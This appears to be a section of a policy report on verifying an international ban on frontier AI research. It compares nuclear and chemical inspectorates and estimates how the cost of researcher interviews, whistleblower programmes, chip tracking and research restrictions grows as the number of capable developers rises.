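The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, rather than inspecting a sample of plants. They have offices on the site, walk round it on most working days and get to know the staff, so they notice things a visiting team would miss. The number of inspectors has to grow with the number of plants, but the United States has only a little over fifty sites and seldom opens a new one. The commission also recovers nearly all its costs through fees on the companies it regulates, so each new plant helps to pay for its own inspectors.

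With two inspectors per site, the IAEA would need over 2,700, about ten times as many as it has. At the same ratio, the OPCW would need about 10,000 for the 5,000 plants in the illustration.

Rival states have also accepted resident inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Thirty people is a lot for one factory, but the treaty named the sites in advance and the number of sites didn't grow.

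In AI, resident inspectors suit the largest developers. Placing two at each of the 13 developers known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would take 26 inspectors. But in the middle case of the earlier illustration, about 16,500 organisations could afford to reproduce a leading model's capability after three years. Placing two at each would take 33,000 inspectors, and most would have nothing to do, because most of those organisations would never attempt it.

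### How well the comparison holds

In the slow case of that illustration, the number of people able to reproduce the capability grows 30-fold in three years. At 2.1% a year, the rate for nuclear material since 2018, a 30-fold increase would take about 165 years. Devices and procedures have helped the IAEA absorb a few per cent more work each year, but we can infer little from this about whether an inspectorate could absorb a tripling each year.

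Nuclear accounting also depends on the fact that uranium and plutonium can't be copied. Inspectors compare what should be at a site with what is there:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − removals − closing stock.

Apart from measurement error and known losses, the difference between the nuclear material a facility has on record and the amount inspectors measure should be zero. If somebody steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, the measured amount falls short of the record. But if somebody copies a model's weights, the original file is still there, and an engineer who teaches a colleague how to train a model knows just as much afterwards. People also change jobs and countries, while a reactor stays in one place. So an inspectorate could keep accurate lists of where researchers work and still have no way to detect that the knowledge had spread to others.

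Chips are much more like plutonium in this respect. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses and looked for an AI equivalent of each, for model development and for compute. The assessment considered how hard each would be technically, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. Krawec discusses three in detail:

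| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as compute use and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

The ratings reflect what somebody could do now, without a treaty. Krawec rates hardware lists lower mainly because they need a central body with the power to demand them. An agreement would create that body, so the lists might then be among the more useful tools. The open-source database needs nobody's permission, but it would miss a group that publishes nothing.

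The database shows how a small staff can follow a large field. The IAEA's version searches the web for chosen keywords, adds new items twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and uses AI to rank them by relevance. An analyst spends five minutes to an hour a day confirming or discarding the entries for a few countries. A similar system could follow many thousands of researchers as long as they kept publishing. Under a research ban, however, people would stop publishing for lawful reasons, so the fact that someone had stopped would be much less informative.

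Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three further differences. The first is that AI hardware has both civilian and military uses, whereas sarin has no civilian use. They slightly overstate the contrast, since most of the OPCW's planned industry inspections are at plants that make ordinary chemicals. Still, nobody has a test for a dangerous model that is as reliable as a chemist's test for sarin in a sample.

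Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At $500,000 each, 275 AI inspectors would cost about $138 million a year in pay alone, which isn't far below the IAEA's regular safeguards budget. This pay gap might narrow under a treaty that banned frontier research, because many people with the right skills would be looking for work. Inspectors may also not need to be the best in the field to check whether somebody has repeated an old result.

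Their last point is that AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, whereas the chemical convention's rules date from 1997 and mostly still work. The IAEA took six years to go from the discovery in Iraq to the Additional Protocol, and more than twenty years later it still had not completed its evaluations for dozens of states.

The same Uppsala University project, a two-day research sprint on 99 inspection mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015, also produced evidence on who should inspect. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues report in *Who Watches?* that in agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. Agreements among many countries used an international body about half the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that such bodies also rely on remote monitoring eight or nine times as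 often as countries that inspect each other.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically. The treaty on Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles scored 54 and a later one on long-range nuclear weapons scored 59, while the global ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectorate, scored 19. They chose the weights themselves, but the gap is too wide to depend much on them. They conclude that verification is strongest when two sides have the same reasons and ability to demand it, and weaker among many countries, even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

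An AI agreement led by the United States and China might begin with that kind of symmetry, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. Falling compute requirements would gradually undermine it as organisations elsewhere became able to cross the threshold. The inspectorate would then need access to more and more countries, many with no comparable AI industry to protect and less reason to want strict inspections.

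## Proposals for monitoring AI researchers, tested against a growing population

Most proposals for monitoring AI researchers assume that there are few of them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes interviews, employment tracking and embedded auditors. Scher has since catalogued 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. Eight are meant to find secret projects, twelve to monitor declared organisations, five to check what declared chips are doing, and three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Baker and colleagues explain in detail how whistleblower programmes could work.

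Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are much less hopeful. They call monitoring the relevant people "likely infeasible" and would rather check hardware, partly because that is easier to scale up. A government can show inspectors what a particular team is doing, but it has great difficulty showing that no other team exists. (Scher is one of the many authors, who don't all endorse every claim.)

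A monitoring programme that works for 5,000 researchers may be unworkable for a million, so whether a measure remains practical depends largely on how quickly its cost grows with the number of researchers.

### How the cost of each measure grows

| Measure | What mainly drives its cost | Effect of doubling the number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | People, and how often inspectors see them | Cost doubles |
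| Employment tracking | People who change jobs or drop out of sight | Cost roughly doubles, from a low base |
| Embedded auditors | Organisations | Cost doubles if the newcomers work in new organisations |
| Anonymous whistleblower line | Reports | Cost rises slowly |
| Automated review of code and training | Code and computation | Cost rises only as far as computing does |

An anonymous reporting line can serve a million people almost as easily as 5,000, but it may not be safe for someone whose government is watching them. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that employers regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. During the visit, employees could also check whether their employer's declarations match what they know.

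This is much safer, but it turns the whistleblower programme into a short interview for everybody, so its cost grows with headcount. Baker and colleagues concede that sending all staff to interviews would be impractical at companies like the chipmaker TSMC or Amazon's cloud division, which have around 100,000 employees each. Small specialties would be easy to cover. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, few enough for inspectors to offer each of them a private meeting.

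Inspectors also have to investigate the reports, but the draft agreement limits them to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Each inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Suppose whistleblowers supply 20 credible reports about one country in the first year, and the number then grows fourfold annually along with the workforce. In the fourth year there would be 1,280 reports, and inspectors could visit fewer than 2% of the sites unless the council raised the cap.

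Scher considers automated review the most promising way to watch declared organisations. An AI system would screen code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only whether it had found restricted research. Inspectors would have to ensure that the review covered everything and that nobody could trick the system, and they would have to deal with false alarms. If 70,000 researchers each make 1,000 code changes a year and the system wrongly flags one change in a thousand, it will produce 70,000 false alarms a year. If each inspector can clear 400 a year, clearing them all would take 175 inspectors.

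The draft's check on the methods used in larger training runs would help too. A covert group might discover a better method on a few chips, but it would risk exposure if it then used the method on a monitored cluster. The work this check takes depends on the number of large runs, so it barely grows with the number of researchers. The check becomes less useful as compute requirements fall, though, because fewer projects need a monitored cluster.

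The monitoring methods available soonest are mostly the ones that scale worst as the number of researchers grows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. It gives a medium rating to AI systems that can examine confidential data and reveal only a harmless result, which would take one to four years. An inspectorate set up next year would therefore have to rely heavily on interviews.

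### How many people could inspectors interview?

The largest population that an inspectorate can cover is

inspectors × interviews per inspector per year × years between interviews.

Suppose an inspectorate has 275 inspectors, as many as the IAEA's core group, and each spends 50 days a year in the field and does two interviews a day. If everyone is due one interview a year, it can cover 275 × 50 × 2 = 27,500 people.

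About 28,000 interviews a year is plenty for the estimated 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies, since inspectors could see each of them about every nine weeks. If inspectors had to cover the 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences, they could interview each person once every two and a half years. With a million people, roughly the number who work for AI hardware companies, the interval would be 36 years.

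The next table shows how many inspectors it would take to interview everyone once a year, now and after three years of growth. Growth of 1.5-fold a year is close to the slow case in the earlier illustration of expert estimates if *a* = 0.5. Fourfold growth a year is between the slow and middle cases if *a* = 1.

| Starting population | Inspectors needed now | After three years at 1.5-fold | After three years at 4-fold |
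|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 169 | 3,200 |
| 70,000 | 700 | 2,363 | 44,800 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 33,750 | 640,000 |

The bottom right figure is impossible because growth would stop before the number of researchers reached the 64 million it implies. The world has only about 47 million professional software developers. But at fourfold growth, even the smallest group, which starts at 5,000 people, would bring the 275 inspectors to their limit in about 15 months, compared with a little over four years at 1.5-fold growth. After three years of fourfold growth, the inspectors would have 320,000 people to cover and could interview each of them about once every 12 years.

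Finding qualified inspectors would probably be harder than paying for them. If an inspector costs $200,000 a year including travel and translation, 10,000 of them would cost $2 billion, about 0.3% of what the largest cloud companies are investing this year. But inspectors would have to know enough about AI training to notice when a researcher's account makes no sense, and many of the best candidates would be people whom the inspectorate wants to interview.

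### What sampling and risk tiers save

An inspectorate that can't interview everyone can choose people at random. The effect on detection depends heavily on the size of the secret project. Suppose that an interview with any member of a secret project has a 10% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If inspectors interview a share *q* of the population each year, their chance of catching a team of *m* people in that year is

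1 − (1 − 0.1*q*)ᵐ.

The table assumes 27,500 interviews a year, with nobody interviewed twice.

| Population | Share interviewed | Team of 200 | Team of 20 | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27,500 | 100% | Over 99% | 88% | 41% |
| 70,000 | 39% | Over 99% | 55% | 18% |
| 320,000 | 9% | 82% | 16% | 4% |
| 1 million | 3% | 42% | 5% | 1% |

Sampling barely lowers the chance of catching large teams. If inspectors interviewed a random quarter of the 27,500 people each year, they would need only a quarter of the staff and would still have a 99% chance of catching the team of 200. Their chance of catching the team of 20 would fall from 88% to 40%, and of catching the team of five from 41% to 12%. These drops are a problem because cheaper training and AI agents both make small teams more capable.

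The 10% figure is a guess, and interviews aren't really independent. It helps that inspectors can compare colleagues' accounts and look for contradictions, but a small and loyal team may reveal nothing. Baker and colleagues share this worry, although the projects they consider use thousands of chips for months and typically involve hundreds of people. The table also assumes that every member of the team is on the inspectors' list, which newcomers to AI wouldn't be.

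With risk tiers, inspectors interview the people who seem most dangerous more often. Suppose that each year they interview 5,000 company researchers, a random 10% of the next 65,000 people, and 1% of a further 930,000. That makes 5,000 + 6,500 + 9,300 = 20,800 interviews, which would require 208 inspectors instead of the 10,000 needed to interview all one million people.

The saving is about 48-fold, but inspectors can make it only once. Growth will cancel it in nine and a half years if every tier grows 1.5-fold a year, and in less than three years if every tier grows fourfold a year.

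Tiers also become less accurate as the compute requirement falls, because people in the outer tiers become able to reach a fixed capability while inspectors still concentrate on the inner tier. A five-person team from the outermost tier would have about a 0.5% chance of being detected in a year.

### Finding hidden computing capacity fails first

If inspectors can't question everyone who might break the agreement, they could look for the machines instead. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: making sure monitored facilities follow the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They ask at what compute threshold each task becomes infeasible, which they call its "enforcement breaking point".

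The first two tasks should remain feasible as the threshold falls. Inspectors can monitor each chip in a declared facility no matter how few chips a violation takes, and a handful of companies make nearly all AI chips and the equipment to produce them. But the costs rise because more organisations could break the rules with the chips they have.

Finding undeclared chips is the first of these proposals to fail, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and are far more numerous than large ones. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of about 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted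 for, enough for a thousand clusters of a thousand chips.

Inspectors would therefore depend most on human sources when the fewest people have information. The problem is easier if governments act early. Once all new chips go to monitored facilities, inspectors only have to find those sold before the agreement began, and an earlier agreement leaves fewer of them to find. Koopmanschap and Barten assume here that chip tracking works and don't examine how rival governments would check each other's tracking.

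Barnett goes further in *The Closing Window* and argues that continued efficiency gains could remove the option of restraint. The paper lists 15 ways this could happen and rates five, including continued algorithmic progress, as almost impossible to reverse. That rating seems right for published methods, since nobody can make people forget them. Barnett thinks controls based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

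How soon that might happen depends on how fast required compute falls. Suppose a gaming card is a tenth as fast as an H100 and its owner is willing to run it for two years. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed, the card could perform about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would come within its reach in almost seven years if required compute falls threefold a year, and in a little over three years if it falls tenfold a year. A real card might not have enough memory for the model, which would delay this.

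Since nobody knows which capability or how much spare hardware will be dangerous, Barnett recommends acting before there are clear signs of danger. The measures proposed for now, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report capabilities, impose a fairly small burden. The same uncertainty is a weaker argument for an immediate research ban, because a ban would burden governments whether or not the danger turned out to be close.

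### Slowing the fall by restricting research

The analysis so far has taken the population's growth rate as fixed, but an agreement could try to lower it by restricting research that makes training cheaper. Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers research on better general-purpose training methods, training spread over many sites and more efficient AI chips. It does not cover specialised applications such as medical diagnosis. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

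Limits on chips wouldn't have the same effect. *Rethinking LLM Advancement (2025)* cites DeepSeek-V3 as a sign that models would keep improving even if developers' computing power stopped growing. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations supports this. Either a cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2 or the cap of eight H100s mentioned earlier would have allowed about half of them. Nine took almost no computation to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Even the Transformer's inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips of a type from 2016.

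The catalogue probably understates the compute behind each innovation, since it leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Using it to predict the effect of a cap also means assuming that researchers would work exactly as they did without one, but they could run their chips for longer or choose experiments that need less compute. Barnett expects caps to matter more in future. If past trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about a thousand H100s. Until then, a limit of sixteen H100s leaves a lot of useful research possible, and governments would have to restrict the research itself to stop it.

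The only available figure for estimating how much a ban would slow progress is Scher's guess that 1% to 10% of the research effort would continue. Converting this into a growth rate also requires knowing how progress depends on effort. If each unit of effort contributes equally, and required compute was falling by a factor of *g* each year before the ban, then with a share *s* of the effort remaining it would fall by a factor of *g* to the power *s* each year. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, losing most of them matters less. A simple way to model this is to replace *s* with its square root.

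For the central estimate of a tenfold fall each year, this gives the following.

| Research effort that continues | Yearly fall, equal contributions | Yearly fall, much duplicated work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 10% | 1.26-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 1% | 1.02-fold | 1.26-fold |

At 1.26-fold a year, the gaming card in the previous example would need about 32 years instead of three to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP capability. At 2.1-fold, it would need about ten. A ban could therefore delay this by many years, even if a tenth of the research continued.

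The ban's effect on the workforce also depends on chip prices. If they keep falling 1.49-fold a year and *a* = 1, the number of organisations able to pay for a given capability grows about 1.9-fold a year in the better of the two 10% cases and about threefold in the worse one. Without a ban, it grows 15-fold. Threefold growth would still overwhelm the interview programme within a few years. The restrictions on chip research matter because the two rates would be 1.26-fold and 2.1-fold if chip prices also stopped falling.

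These figures probably overstate how quickly a ban would take effect. A ban stops people from inventing new methods, but small developers can keep adopting published ones they haven't used yet, as contestants did in the NanoGPT speedrun. The remaining 1% to 10% of researchers may also be unusually capable, especially if a government employs them. And if AI systems can do the research, the number of willing humans no longer limits it.

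A research ban is supposed to limit the work of monitoring people, but it also depends on that monitoring. Inspectors have to enforce the ban from the start, when the relevant group numbers in the thousands or tens of thousands. On the figures above, interviewing everyone in the group yearly would then take between 50 and several hundred inspectors, which seems manageable. If enforcement is weak in those years, the compute requirement keeps falling and the group grows, which makes enforcement harder.

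Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and describes how these could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government might also refuse to let inspectors into its classified research programmes, which would make its rivals suspicious even if it had no secret AI project. There are few top researchers, however, so it would be hard to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. Barnett rates a failure of research restrictions as difficult, but not almost impossible, to reverse. That may be too optimistic, since any method discovered and shared during the failure would remain available afterwards.

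### Privacy, repression and lawful research

Governments could use many of these measures against people who have done nothing wrong. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and damage to legitimate research, and considers whistleblower programmes among the least risky measures. Others are very intrusive, such as monitoring software on work devices, secure workplaces that ban personal phones, and sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project.

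Proposals differ on whether to develop better lie detection. Scher lists this research as an option, though near the bottom of the list for finding covert projects. Baker and colleagues say that more reliable lie detection could make interviews much stronger, but they don't recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. Existing polygraphs are poor screening tools, and the number of false positives rises as the population grows. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest people would flag 250 out of 5,000 and 16,000 out of 320,000.

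Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that the current path is worse because, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also note that governments already restrict nuclear research and carry out extensive surveillance, and suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and control by several countries.

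This reply will persuade people who think superintelligence is likely and would concentrate power, but anyone who doubts either claim will see only the costs. The reply also weakens as the covered workforce grows. Regular interviews for 5,000 specialists would resemble the security checks people in nuclear weapons programmes already accept. If the same duties applied to hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom work in hospitals or universities, the agreement would put much of a profession under surveillance because of what its members might be able to do.

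Protecting researchers during the interviews can conflict with getting honest answers from them. Under the draft, a researcher's home government may oversee an interview to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but a researcher who knows about a secret government project can hardly mention it in front of that government's observer. Private meetings, which Baker and colleagues propose, would solve this problem but would give foreign inspectors private access to people who know commercial and military secrets. Harack and colleagues think personnel-based checks expose far more sensitive information than hardware checks do, and may be unsuitable where such information is involved.

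Rewards for whistleblowers raise a similar problem. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement might produce no fines to share, and Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see payments as bribing their citizens to defect. The draft relies on asylum instead.

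Lawful research would suffer mainly from delay and caution. Organisations doing work close to the banned topics would have to register their plans in advance and submit results before publication. Automated checks could make this fast, but a researcher often can't predict what a result will be useful for. The ban on teaching prohibited research may be even harder to apply, because a course on training efficient medical models covers much of what a student would need to train a general model.

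Governments could reduce the need for surveillance by giving researchers other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. At $330,000 a year each, the figure used earlier for the typical cost of an AI researcher or engineer, employing 5,000 people would cost about $1.7 billion a year and employing 70,000 would cost $23 billion. Most could presumably find permitted work without help, so the actual cost would be lower, but it would still rise with each group the agreement added.
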